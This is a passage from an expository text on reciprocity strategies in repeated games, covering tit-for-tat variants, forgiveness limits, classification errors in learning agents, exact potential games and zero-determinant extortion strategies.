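Boerlijst and colleagues reach almost the same threshold using a different test, evolutionary stability. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if no other strategy can spread by selection in a population where everyone uses it. They find that win-stay-lose-shift is stable if T + δP < R + δR and players occasionally carry out the wrong action by mistake. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* likewise describes win-stay-lose-shift as stable when the benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough and mistakes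 are rare enough.

The rule does badly against unconditional defectors. After each round of mutual defection the labels match, so the player cooperates in the next round and earns nothing. With the standard payoffs, the player averages 0.5 per round, half of what tit-for-tat earns in the long run, while the defector averages 3.

### When cooperating pays against a reactive opponent

An agent may also have to choose a response to an opponent that reciprocates only to some extent. For the donation game, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives the average payoff per round when two reactive strategies meet in a very long game. The strategies are (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂), and their degrees of reciprocity are r₁ = p₁ − q₁ and r₂ = p₂ − q₂.

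Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability larger by r₂ after a cooperation. Therefore x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, and in the same way x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂. Solving the two equations gives

x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) and x₂ = (q₂ + r₂q₁)/(1 − r₁r₂).

Player 1 receives b whenever player 2 cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is

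π₁ = bx₂ − cx₁ = [b(q₂ + r₂q₁) − c(q₁ + r₁q₂)]/(1 − r₁r₂).

The formula breaks down when r₁r₂ = 1. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) notes that this happens only when two exact tit-for-tat players meet, or two players who always do the opposite of their opponent's previous move. In both cases, the result depends on the opening moves however long the game lasts.

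To find out when cooperation pays, substitute player 2's cooperation rate into player 1's payoff:

π₁ = b(q₂ + r₂x₁) − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Each extra unit of cooperation by player 1 directly lowers its payoff by c and raises it by br₂ through player 2's response. Cooperating more therefore increases player 1's payoff exactly when r₂ is greater than c/b. Player 2's overall kindness, which q₂ partly measures, affects player 1's payoff but not whether player 1 should cooperate more or less.

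If b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Two opponents playing (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.7) both answer cooperation with cooperation 90% of the time, but the first has a degree of reciprocity of 0.6, which is above the threshold, and the second has 0.2, which is below it.

| Player's strategy | Payoff against (0.9, 0.3) | Payoff against (0.9, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.5 | 1.75 |
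| Always defect | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A player should always cooperate with the less forgiving opponent and always defect against the more forgiving one. Tit-for-tat is second-best against both. More generally, Lesigang and colleagues show that in additive games, at least one best response to any reactive strategy is to play the same action in every round. A player who knew its opponent's degree of reciprocity would therefore not need to reciprocate. Tit-for-tat is useful to a player who does not know this, or who wants to influence how the opponent behaves.

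Lesigang and colleagues also identify every reactive strategy that is a Nash equilibrium with itself in a very long additive game. For the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, their conditions give three families. In the first, p = 1 and q is at most 2/3, and the players cooperate with each other. In the second, q = 0 and p is at most 1/3, and they defect. In the third, called *equalizers*, r = 1/3, and the opponent earns the same amount whatever it does.

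Their method also covers games with more than two labels. Suppose players can cooperate (giving 3 at a cost of 1), defect, or choose a moderate action that gives 2 at a cost of 0.5. Mutual cooperation pays 2. To deter moderation, a player must give back no more than 2.5 on average after a moderate action, and to deter defection, no more than 2 on average after a defection. Copying the opponent's label meets both limits, since it gives back 2 for moderation and nothing for defection. A milder player could answer every defection with the moderate action, and the opponent would still gain nothing by defecting. In the researchers' simulations of this game, random newcomers displaced strategies that settle on cooperation more often than those that settle on moderation, even though mutual moderation pays only 1.5.

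### One wrong move

So far the players have always done what they intended. Now suppose two players, A and B, follow the same rule and have been cooperating, but A defects by mistake in round 2. This is an *execution error*, an unintended action that both players see. The table lists A's action and then B's for each round, assuming no further mistakes.

| Rule both players follow | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
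|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if B forgives | CC | DC | CC | CC | CC |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if B retaliates and A forgives | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |

The tit-for-tat players keep taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 each instead of 3, until one of them makes another mistake. If the player who was due to defect makes it, both cooperate from then on. If the player who was due to cooperate makes it, both defect from then on. In either case, one further mistake starts the alternation again.

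Every state lasts equally long on average, because the chance of a mistake is the same in each. The pair always returns to alternation after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and from alternation it is equally likely to move to either one. It therefore spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The long-run average payoff is ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, which Boerlijst and colleagues write as (R + S + T + P)/4. Making mistakes rarer does not improve this average, since it only makes each state last longer.

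A little forgiveness greatly increases cooperation when players make mistakes. Between two generous players, each defection leads to another with probability 1 − q. With q = 1/3, a single mistake produces three defections on average, counting the mistake itself. The equations for reactive strategies show that, in the long run, two players using the same strategy each cooperate in a share q/(1 − r) of rounds. If every intended action goes wrong 1% of the time, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in 50% of rounds. Players who forgive one defection in ten cooperate in about 92%, and players who forgive one in three in about 97%.

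Win-stay-lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat repair a mistake in the same number of rounds but divide the loss differently. Each player would have earned 6 points over rounds 2 and 3 if both had kept cooperating. Under contrite tit-for-tat, A earns 5 and then 0, B earns 0 and then 5, and each loses one point. Under win-stay-lose-shift, A earns 5 and then 1, while B earns 0 and then 1. B therefore loses five points, and A, who made the mistake, loses nothing, which is why win-stay-lose-shift cannot deter deliberate defection with the standard payoffs.

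Contrite tit-for-tat also passes the test of subgame perfection that ordinary tit-for-tat fails. There are three situations to check with the standard payoffs:

- If both players have the same standing, both are supposed to cooperate. A player who defects gets 5 and then accepts 0, instead of 3 and 3, so cooperating is best when δ ≥ 2/3.
- If the player is in bad standing, it is supposed to cooperate while the opponent retaliates. Defecting would earn 1 instead of 0 but delay the return to cooperation by a round, so cooperating is best when δ ≥ 1/3.
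- If the opponent is in bad standing, the player is supposed to retaliate. This earns 5 instead of 3, and cooperation resumes in the next round either way.

Contrite tit-for-tat is therefore subgame perfect for every δ from 2/3 upwards, whereas ordinary tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect for any δ. This is because the player who defected first answers retaliation with another defection under tit-for-tat, but not under contrite tit-for-tat.

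Boerlijst and colleagues tested contrite tit-for-tat in simulated populations where players made execution errors in 0.1% of moves. Strategies that scored well spread, and random new ones kept appearing. The researchers ran 100 simulations with a temptation payoff of T = 5.5 and 100 with T = 3.5, each starting from unconditional defectors. Contrite tit-for-tat or close variants took over in 79 of the runs with T = 5.5 and 71 of those with T = 3.5. The other 21 runs with T = 5.5 ended with Remorse or similar strategies. Remorse players cooperate only if they were in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the last round. Win-stay-lose-shift and its variants took over in 20 of the runs with T = 3.5.

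Stability does not guarantee that a population will cooperate. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, found that when players make mistakes, a modified tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, but so is unconditional defection.

The standings are extra information that an agent may not have. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a strategy that combines tit-for-tat with its opposite and does not need standings. It corrects execution errors without using randomness or leaving the player open to repeated exploitation.

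How well a response rule handles mistakes also depends on the order of play. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) examines games in which players take turns rather than move together. In these games, two tit-for-tat players defect on every turn after one mistaken defection, since each copies the defection it has just seen. Two win-stay-lose-shift players also fail to recover, and fall into a cycle in which each cooperates on only one turn in three. The strategy that the paper calls Forgiver restores cooperation within three rounds. Boerlijst and colleagues report that contrite tit-for-tat remains evolutionarily stable when players take turns, and that it or its variants took over in all their simulations of such games.

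### How much forgiveness is safe

A player who forgives too often gives its opponent a reason to defect. In a very long game with the standard payoffs, the two plans that threaten tit-for-tat also limit how often a generous player using (1, q) can forgive.

An opponent who always defects earns 5 when forgiven, which happens with probability q, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than the 3 it would earn by cooperating as long as q ≤ 1/2. An opponent who alternates earns 5 in each round in which it defects, because the generous player has just seen it cooperate. In each round in which it cooperates, it earns 3 if the generous player forgives the previous defection and 0 otherwise. Its average is (5 + 3q)/2, which is no better than 3 as long as q ≤ 1/3. The highest safe probability of forgiveness is therefore 1/3.

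At q = 0.4, an opponent would earn 2.6 by always defecting but 3.1 by alternating. A designer who tested the agent only against unconditional defectors would miss this problem. The c/b threshold does not carry over to the standard payoffs because the best response here is neither constant cooperation nor constant defection.

These limits are the earlier continuation probabilities subtracted from 1. A defection meets no retaliation if the game ends first, with probability 1 − δ, or if the player forgives it, with probability q. The chance of retaliation in the next round is therefore δ(1 − q), which must be at least 2/3 with the standard payoffs to prevent exploitation. If δ = 0.9, q can be no higher than about 0.26, so a player who forgave a third of defections would be open to exploitation.

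Both plans give the same limit in the donation game. For very long games, Glynatsi and colleagues put it at q ≤ 1 − c/b, so q can be at most 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. A player who forgives exactly that often is an equalizer. Its opponent averages 2 per round whether it cooperates, defects or mixes the two, so the opponent has no reason to prefer either action. An agent meant to encourage cooperation should therefore forgive somewhat less often than the maximum.

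Even safe forgiveness loses points against an opponent who never cooperates. With the standard payoffs and q = 1/3, a generous player averages 2/3 of a point per round against an unconditional defector, while the defector averages 2⅓. If the player used tit-for-tat instead, both would average about 1.

An agent can also base its forgiveness on more than the last round. Glynatsi and colleagues consider strategies that count how many of the opponent's last n actions were defections. In the donation game, each defection in memory must lower the highest safe chance of cooperating by c/(nb). With b = 3, c = 1 and a memory of three rounds, the chance can be at most 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, breaks this limit because it never punishes a single defection. An opponent who alternates between cooperating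 and defecting is therefore never punished, and averages 4 per round with the standard payoffs. In the researchers' simulations of evolving populations, longer memory raised cooperation when strategies could take account of the order of the opponent's actions, but not when they could only count defections.

### When the players remember different histories

Contrite tit-for-tat works because A and B agree about what happened: both know that A defected without cause. A *classification error* removes this agreement. Suppose that both players are contrite and cooperate in round 2, but A classifies B's action as a defection, and B has no way of knowing this.

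| Round | A's action | B's action | A's record | B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both cooperated | Both cooperated |
| 2 | C | C | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 3 | D | C | A retaliated | A defected without cause |
| 4 | C | D | B defected without cause | B retaliated |
| 5 | D | C | A retaliated | A defected without cause |

From round 3 onwards the players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5. Contrition cannot help because each player, by its own records, has followed the rule perfectly and never defected without cause. By Boerlijst and colleagues' calculation, Remorse does worse, averaging (T + S + 2P)/4 after one such error, or 1.75 with the standard payoffs.

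*Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same deadlock in conflicts where the sides disagree about who was the aggressor. Neither will apologise, because "each side thinks they are owed an apology". The paper criticises existing formal theories of cooperation for assuming, usually implicitly, that both players know the same history.

Rules that assign no blame handle errors better. After a defection, a generous player forgives with the same probability no matter who was at fault, so it repairs classification errors as well as execution errors. Win-stay-lose-shift players also recover. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 2, A alone defects in round 3, both defect in round 4, and both cooperate in round 5.

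Win-stay-lose-shift does not deter defection with the standard payoffs, but Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant, Prudent Pavlov, that does. Its players return to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection instead of one. An agent following it must track how far through the punishment it is, but not the opponent's standing. The variant is evolutionarily stable when R + δR + δ²R exceeds T + δP + δ²P, which holds for δ above about 0.62 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It repairs both kinds of error, but each repair takes an extra round of mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector, a player using it cooperates in vain every third round.

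### Agents that learn their categories

An agent that learns its categories from data normally makes some classification errors. Let α be the chance that it classifies a cooperative action as a defection, and β the chance that it classifies a defection as cooperation. An agent designed to play (p, q) then cooperates with probability p(1 − α) + qα after a cooperative action and q(1 − β) + pβ after a defection. Its actual degree of reciprocity is the first probability minus the second, or (p − q)(1 − α − β).

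Misclassification therefore multiplies the strength of reciprocity by 1 − α − β. With b = 3 and c = 1, an opponent has reason to cooperate only if the result is above 1/3. A tit-for-tat agent can tolerate many errors, because its opponents have reason to cooperate until the two error rates add up to 2/3, but a generous agent can tolerate fewer. If α and β are both 10%, the greatest safe forgiveness, q, falls from 0.67 to 0.58, so the maximum calculated for perfect perception would be too high.

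The split of errors between α and β matters even more for how often two such agents cooperate. When two tit-for-tat agents with the same error rates meet, each cooperates in a share β/(α + β) of rounds. That share is 50% if both rates are 5%, but 90% if α is 1% and β is 9%. The degree of reciprocity is 0.9 in both cases, so opponents have equal reason to cooperate. An agent that reads doubtful actions as cooperative therefore gets much the same benefit as one that deliberately forgives.

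This calculation assumes that errors occur at random. An opponent who discovers which defections the agent misreads can choose those every time. Against that opponent, β is effectively 1 and the agent no longer reciprocates. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, if the agent otherwise makes no errors, the opponent earns 3 per round by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Random forgiveness does not have this weakness, because the opponent cannot make it more likely by choosing particular actions.

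Errors that always go the other way are just as damaging, and none of the rules repairs them. Suppose A classifies every cooperative action by B as a defection, perhaps because B's body or position differs from anything in A's training data. Under tit-for-tat, A defects from the second round on, B copies it, and each then earns 1 per round. Under win-stay-lose-shift, the pair cycles through CC, DC, CD and DD, and each averages 2.25 per round. A rule can restore cooperation after an isolated error, but this error recurs whenever B cooperates.

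An agent that can see its own payoffs can catch this kind of error. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperated and received 3 knows that its opponent cooperated too, whatever label its classifier gave, because a defection would have left it with 0. If A compared its payoffs with its classifier's labels for a few rounds, it would find that they disagreed every time B cooperated, and could correct the category. This check requires payoffs that arrive promptly and depend only on the two players' actions.

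## Which games let an opponent exploit tit-for-tat

An agent that represents its opponent's actions as it represents its own can copy the opponent's last move in any game where both players have the same actions, but doing so is not always safe. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who notices the copying can win every round after that. A designer needs to know whether copying is safe in a particular game before choosing the rule, and cannot find out by simulating every possible opponent.

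Duersch and colleagues found a test for whether an opponent can exploit tit-for-tat in a symmetric two-player game, where the players have the same actions and swapping their actions swaps their payoffs. They assume the most dangerous possible opponent, one who knows that it faces tit-for-tat, knows what the first move will be, has unlimited patience and never makes a mistake. Tit-for-tat is exploitable if this opponent can keep pulling further ahead of the tit-for-tat player. Whether the opponent earns more by defecting than by cooperating is a separate question, because that depends only on its own payoff.

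### Measuring the lead

Write π(x, y) for the payoff to a player who chooses x when the other chooses y. The *relative payoff* is the difference between the two players' payoffs in a round:

Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x).

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator has a relative payoff of 5, the cooperator has −5, and both have 0 if they make the same move. The opponent's total lead is the sum of its relative payoffs over all rounds.

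Even a good copying rule may fall behind at the start, because its first move might suit the opponent. An unconditional defector takes a 5-point lead over a tit-for-tat player in the first round and gains nothing more after that. Duersch and colleagues therefore call a rule *essentially unbeatable* if the opponent's total lead, after any number of rounds, never exceeds the largest lead that a single round allows. Tit-for-tat meets this standard in the prisoner's dilemma, where the limit is 5 points.

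Some rules more forgiving than tit-for-tat do not meet this standard. An unconditional defector keeps extending its lead over players who use win-stay-lose-shift or generous tit-for-tat for as long as the game lasts.

### A score for every action

In an *exact potential game*, every outcome can be assigned a number, its potential, so that whenever one player alone changes action, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. The prisoner's dilemma is an example, with a potential of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for each outcome with a single defector, and 6 for mutual defection. Switching to defection against a cooperator raises both the player's payoff and the potential from 3 to 5. Switching to defection against a defector raises the payoff from 0 to 1 and the potential from 5 to 6.

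Duersch and colleagues prove that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in every symmetric two-player game that has an exact potential, and in no others.

Looking for a potential by trial and error would be tedious, but there is an equivalent condition that is easier to check. A symmetric game has an exact potential precisely when every action x can have a score f(x) such that

Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y).

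In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation scores 0 and defection 5. (Adding the score of the opponent's action to a player's own payoff gives the potentials of 3, 5, 5 and 6.)

The test gives one action, chosen freely as a reference, a score of 0 and scores each other action by its relative payoff against the reference. A game passes if, for every remaining pair of actions, the difference between their scores matches their relative payoff. A game with ten actions has 36 such pairs, a game with three has one, and a game with two has none, so every symmetric game with two actions passes.

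Rock-paper-scissors fails the condition that each action can be given a score so that the difference between the players' payoffs always equals the difference between their actions' scores. Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss −1, and give rock a score of 0. Paper beats rock by 2, so it must score 2, and scissors loses to rock by 2, so it must score −2. Paper should then beat scissors by 4, but it loses by 2.

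### Why the scores decide the matter

Suppose the actions do have scores. The opponent plays x₁, x₂ and x₃, while the tit-for-tat player opens with y₁ and then copies, playing x₁ and x₂. After three rounds the opponent's lead is

[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₃) − f(x₂)] = f(x₃) − f(y₁).

Each of the opponent's actions contributes to its relative payoff in one round, and the tit-for-tat player cancels that contribution by copying the action in the next. Only the opponent's latest action, x₃, and the tit-for-tat player's first, y₁, are left uncancelled. The opponent's total relative payoff therefore equals its relative payoff in a single round where x₃ meets y₁, so it cannot exceed the largest single-round lead. The same cancellation works for any number of rounds, so the limit holds whenever the game ends.

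For the other direction, suppose that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable, and take any three actions a, b and c. If the opponent repeats the cycle a, b, c, the tit-for-tat player is always one step behind, so a meets c, b meets a, and c meets b. The opponent's lead therefore changes in each cycle by

Δ(a, c) + Δ(b, a) + Δ(c, b).

This sum cannot be positive, or the lead would grow without limit. But the opponent could also run the cycle backwards, which reverses the sign of every term, so the sum cannot be negative either. The sum is therefore zero for any three actions. Rearranging gives Δ(a, b) = Δ(a, c) − Δ(b, c). If we fix c as the reference and let f(x) = Δ(x, c), this equation becomes the score condition.

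Duersch and colleagues illustrate the result with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0. The table compares chicken with rock-paper-scissors. Each pair of moves lists the opponent's first and the tit-for-tat player's second.

| Round | Moves in chicken | Opponent's total lead | Moves in rock-paper-scissors | Opponent's total lead |
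|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight, swerve | 3 | paper, rock | 2 |
| 2 | swerve, straight | 0 | scissors, paper | 4 |
| 3 | straight, swerve | 3 | rock, scissors | 6 |
| 4 | straight, straight | 3 | paper, rock | 8 |

In chicken, the opponent can win a round only by going straight while the tit-for-tat player swerves, which gains it 3 points. To make that player swerve again, the opponent must first swerve while the player goes straight, which loses the 3 points, so its lead never exceeds 3. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can win every round by choosing the move that beats its own previous one, since tit-for-tat copies that move. Ueda (2022) notes in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* that a player who chose among the three moves at random, with equal probability, would break even on average.

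The cancellation also depends on the tit-for-tat agent copying its opponent's actions correctly. In the prisoner's dilemma, every defection that the agent misreads as cooperation adds 5 points to the opponent's lead, and every cooperative action that it misreads as defection subtracts 5. If the agent misreads one defection in ten, an unconditional defector gains half a point per round, and the lead keeps growing. The theorem covers only the game and the rule, so an agent with an imperfect classifier can still lose by more than the limit.

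### Copying only when behind

A more cautious copier could keep its own action unless the opponent has just earned more, a rule Duersch and colleagues call *imitate-if-better*. Like every rule that always copies the opponent after falling behind in a round, whatever it does otherwise, this rule is essentially unbeatable in exact potential games. Such a player either copies the opponent's last action or keeps one that scores at least as high, so the opponent's lead is never larger than it would be against tit-for-tat.

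Imitate-if-better is also safe in some games where tit-for-tat is not. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three actions. The table shows the opponent's relative payoff, with the opponent's actions on the left and the copier's along the top.

| | Copier plays A | Copier plays B | Copier plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent plays A** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Opponent plays B** | −1 | 0 | −10 |
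| **Opponent plays C** | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The actions in this game can't be given consistent scores. With A as the reference, B scores −1 and C scores 1, so C should beat B by 2, but it beats B by 10. An opponent can exploit tit-for-tat by cycling through A, B and C. The opponent loses 1 point when its A meets C, loses 1 when its B meets A, and wins 10 when its C meets B, for a gain of 8 every three rounds. An imitate-if-better player stays at C once it reaches it, because no action outscores C, and the opponent's total lead never exceeds 10.

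In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit both tit-for-tat and imitate-if-better. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) proved that an opponent can exploit imitate-if-better without limit exactly when the game contains a set of actions in which each action loses to another in the set. The smallest such sets have three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors. This condition does not depend on the size of each win or loss, but tit-for-tat's safety does. Tit-for-tat is safe only if, for any actions A, B and C, A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

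The drawback of this extra safety in the prisoner's dilemma is that an imitate-if-better player never stops defecting once it starts, because a defector never earns less than its opponent. If the player opens with cooperation, it plays grim trigger, and even its own mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. If it opens with defection, it defects forever, even against an opponent that always cooperates.

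Imitate-if-better also extends to larger groups, where the player copies whoever did best, if that person did better than the player. Ueda proved that no one can outscore such a player in the long run in what he calls unexploitable games. In these games, any set of actions the players might choose from includes one whose user never earns less than anyone else. The simplest example is the public goods game, in which people decide whether to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. Contributing nothing is the action that protects an imitator from being outscored, because those who pay nothing never earn less than those who pay.

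### Markets, shared resources and matching pennies

The theorem covers many games that economists study. It applies whenever each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own action, a part that depends on the other's action, and a part that stays the same if the two players swap actions. Subtracting one payoff from the other cancels the last part, and the first two give the scores. Payoffs in additive games have only the first two parts, so the theorem covers every symmetric additive game, including the donation game and its version with a third, moderate action.

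Duersch and colleagues list seven further examples:

- two firms choosing how much to produce when the price falls steadily with total output (Cournot competition)
- two firms setting prices for similar but distinct products
- two people contributing to a public good
- two people drawing on a common resource such as a fishery
- joint work whose result depends on whoever makes less effort
- a relationship in which each person's effort makes the other's more worthwhile
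- two traders searching for each other.

In the first of these, suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 18, the most they can both earn. If one firm plays tit-for-tat and its rival raises output to 6, the price falls to 3 and the rival earns 18 while the tit-for-tat firm earns 9. In the next round the tit-for-tat firm also produces 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Under the guarantee, the rival can keep its lead of 9 but cannot increase it. A rival that cares about its own profit does best in the long run by producing 3.

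Many rules that seem smarter do worse here. For example, a firm might predict its rival's output from past rounds and choose the most profitable reply. If the rival always produces 6, the firm learns to expect this and settles on 3, the best reply. The rival then earns 18 in every round while the firm earns 9, so the rival's lead grows without limit. Duersch and colleagues point out that an opponent can exploit many common learning rules by committing to an action in this way. They got the idea for their work from an earlier experiment, described in *Unbeatable Imitation*, in which people played a Cournot game against computers programmed with various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied whichever player had done better in the previous round.

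Matching pennies has only two actions, yet an opponent can exploit a copier completely. If the copier wins when the coins match, the opponent alternates between heads and tails. If the copier wins when they differ, the opponent shows heads every time. Either way, the copier loses every round after the first. This does not contradict the theorem, because matching pennies isn't symmetric. In a symmetric game, two players who do the same thing receive the same payoff, but in matching pennies one wins and the other loses. Relabelling the actions cannot change that, since every outcome has a winner and a loser.

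### Forcing a relation between the payoffs

Tit-for-tat does more than limit the opponent's lead. In the long run it makes the two players' average payoffs equal, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that this is one case of a much more general kind of control. A player using a *zero-determinant strategy* responds only to the last round, but forces the average payoffs s₁ and s₂ to satisfy an equation of the form

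αs₁ + βs₂ + γ = 0,

with constants α, β and γ that the player has some freedom to choose. The name comes from a determinant in the original proof, which the strategy makes equal to zero.

A simpler argument shows why such control is possible. The player has some chance of cooperating after each of the four outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own action first). Subtracting 1 from the chances after CC and CD, where the player has just cooperated, and leaving the other two unchanged gives four numbers that measure how far the player moves towards or away from cooperation after each outcome. Over a long game these movements must average out to zero, because the player's chance of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling for ever. If the player chooses its probabilities so that the movements are proportional to some combination of the payoffs, that combination must also average out to zero.

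After the four outcomes, tit-for-tat's chances of cooperating are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the movements are 0, −1, 1 and 0. The player's payoff minus the opponent's is 0, −5, 5 and 0, which is five times the movement in each case. Because the movements average zero, the difference between the payoffs does too.

Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, proved that tit-for-tat equalises the players' average payoffs in a symmetric two-player game if and only if the game is an exact potential game. These are the same games in which tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable. The two guarantees differ slightly, because equal averages in an endless game do not limit the opponent's lead after, say, six rounds, while being essentially unbeatable limits it at every point.

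Two of Ueda's examples show that a small change in payoffs can remove both guarantees. Both are zero-sum games with three actions. In the first, action 2 wins 2 points against action 1, action 3 wins 1 point against action 1, and action 2 wins 1 point against action 3. An opponent who repeatedly cycles through actions 1, 3 and 2 against a tit-for-tat player wins 1 point twice and loses 2 points once per cycle, for no net gain. The second game is identical except that actions 1 and 2 tie. The same cycle now wins twice and ties once, so the opponent takes an average of 2/3 of a point per round from the tit-for-tat player.

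### Extortion

Press and Dyson's best-known strategies force an unequal division. A player using *extortion* makes its own gain over the payoff for mutual defection a fixed multiple χ of the opponent's gain:

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P), with χ greater than 1.

An opponent can raise its own score by cooperating more, so one that adapts to maximize its score will end up cooperating, while the extorter takes the larger share.

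With the standard payoffs and χ = 3, one such strategy is to cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being the only one to cooperate, 7/26 after being the only one to defect, and 0 after mutual defection. If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It earns about 3.73 per round and the opponent about 1.91, so their gains over 1 are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If the opponent always defects, the extorter soon stops cooperating and both earn 1. Tit-for-tat is the limiting case of χ = 1, where the players share the gains equally.

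The extorter's gains are limited because it has to leave the opponent some reason to cooperate. As χ grows, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4⅓ and the opponent's falls towards 1, which the opponent could get by defecting. Press and Dyson proved that the opponent gains nothing by remembering more rounds than the extorter, because some strategy based only on the rounds the extorter remembers would give the same result.

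The opponent can benefit from believing that the extorter might change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the proposal or leave both with nothing. An opponent may refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of a better offer. But if the extorter has fixed its strategy and stopped monitoring the game, refusing only lowers the opponent's own score.

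### Unequal players and friends

Many real interactions are not symmetric. Suppose Bill can send Rose water worth 4 to her, and Rose can send Bill water worth 2 to him, each at a cost of 1. If both copy whether the other helped and both always help, Rose earns 3 per round and Bill earns 1. Ueda (2023), in *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, extended the control of payoffs to games like this one. In an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma with an exact potential, at least one player can force the equation

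s₁ − (T₁ + S₁)/2 = s₂ − (T₂ + S₂)/2,

where each player's own temptation and sucker's payoff set a baseline for that player. The one who can do this is the player with less to gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which here is Bill.

Ueda's formula gives Bill a modified tit-for-tat. He helps with probability 3/4 after both have helped, never after he alone has helped, always after Rose alone has helped, and with probability 1/4 after neither has helped. If Rose always helps, Bill helps in 80% of rounds, and he averages 1.2 points while she averages 2.2. If she never helps, he still helps in 20% of rounds, and he averages −0.2 while she averages 0.8. Either way, Rose averages exactly 1 point more than Bill. Whether that is fair depends on whether the baselines are fair, which the mathematics does not settle. With symmetric payoffs, the baselines are equal and the formula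 reduces to ordinary tit-for-tat.

Another way to deal with unequal roles is to copy someone in the same role. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) describes Alice and Bob, who work for the same firm and each face a competitor from a second firm. Alice decides how much apple juice to produce and Bob how much orange juice, in separate markets that work the same way. Alice copies Bob's last decision and wants to do at least as well as he does. She can match his actions to hers without a role swap, even if the game between the two firms is asymmetric.

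However, this replaces one restriction with a stricter one. Ueda proved that tit-for-tat or imitate-if-better can guarantee that Alice won't fall behind Bob only if her payoff depends solely on her own action. Otherwise, the same decision can yield different payoffs in the two markets. Suppose it yields 1 against a mild competitor and −1 against an aggressive one, and Bob has the mild competitor while Alice has the aggressive one. If Bob keeps making that decision and Alice copies him, she falls another 2 points behind in every round, and copying can't help because she is already doing what he does. Ueda calls the games that meet the condition "almost nonsense situations", since a player's competitors have no effect on the player's payoff.

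Adding exploration helps in a wider range of games. If an imitate-if-better player sometimes tries a random action after falling behind, it will eventually find an action that guarantees the highest possible payoff, if one exists, and keep playing it. Against a real competitor, often no such action exists.

### Unbeaten and badly paid

None of these guarantees determines how much a player will earn. Unconditional defection is also essentially unbeatable in the prisoner's dilemma, since no opponent can outscore a defector. Two unconditional defectors earn 1 point each per round, while two tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation earn 3 each. A tit-for-tat player earns more because its opponents have a reason to cooperate, which is a separate property from being essentially unbeatable.

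*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) shows that two extorters who play each other hold each other's surplus to zero, so each earns only the payoff for mutual defection. An extortion strategy that spreads through a population will therefore meet itself more often and do worse. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. In *From extortion to generosity* (2013), simulated populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies, which never outscore an opponent but encourage mutual cooperation.

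A player who cares only about not losing can also end up with a much lower payoff. Against the extorter with χ = 3, an opponent who always cooperates finishes far behind but earns 1.91 per round. If it always defected, it would tie with the extorter but earn only 1 per round.

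## Reciprocating when cooperation takes many steps

In every game so far, each player has made one choice per round, and each choice has had a fixed effect. Much real cooperation takes many steps. Keeping a shared river clean, for example, takes hours of work, and no single movement is cooperative in itself, so an agent that wants to return such help cannot just copy the other's last movement.

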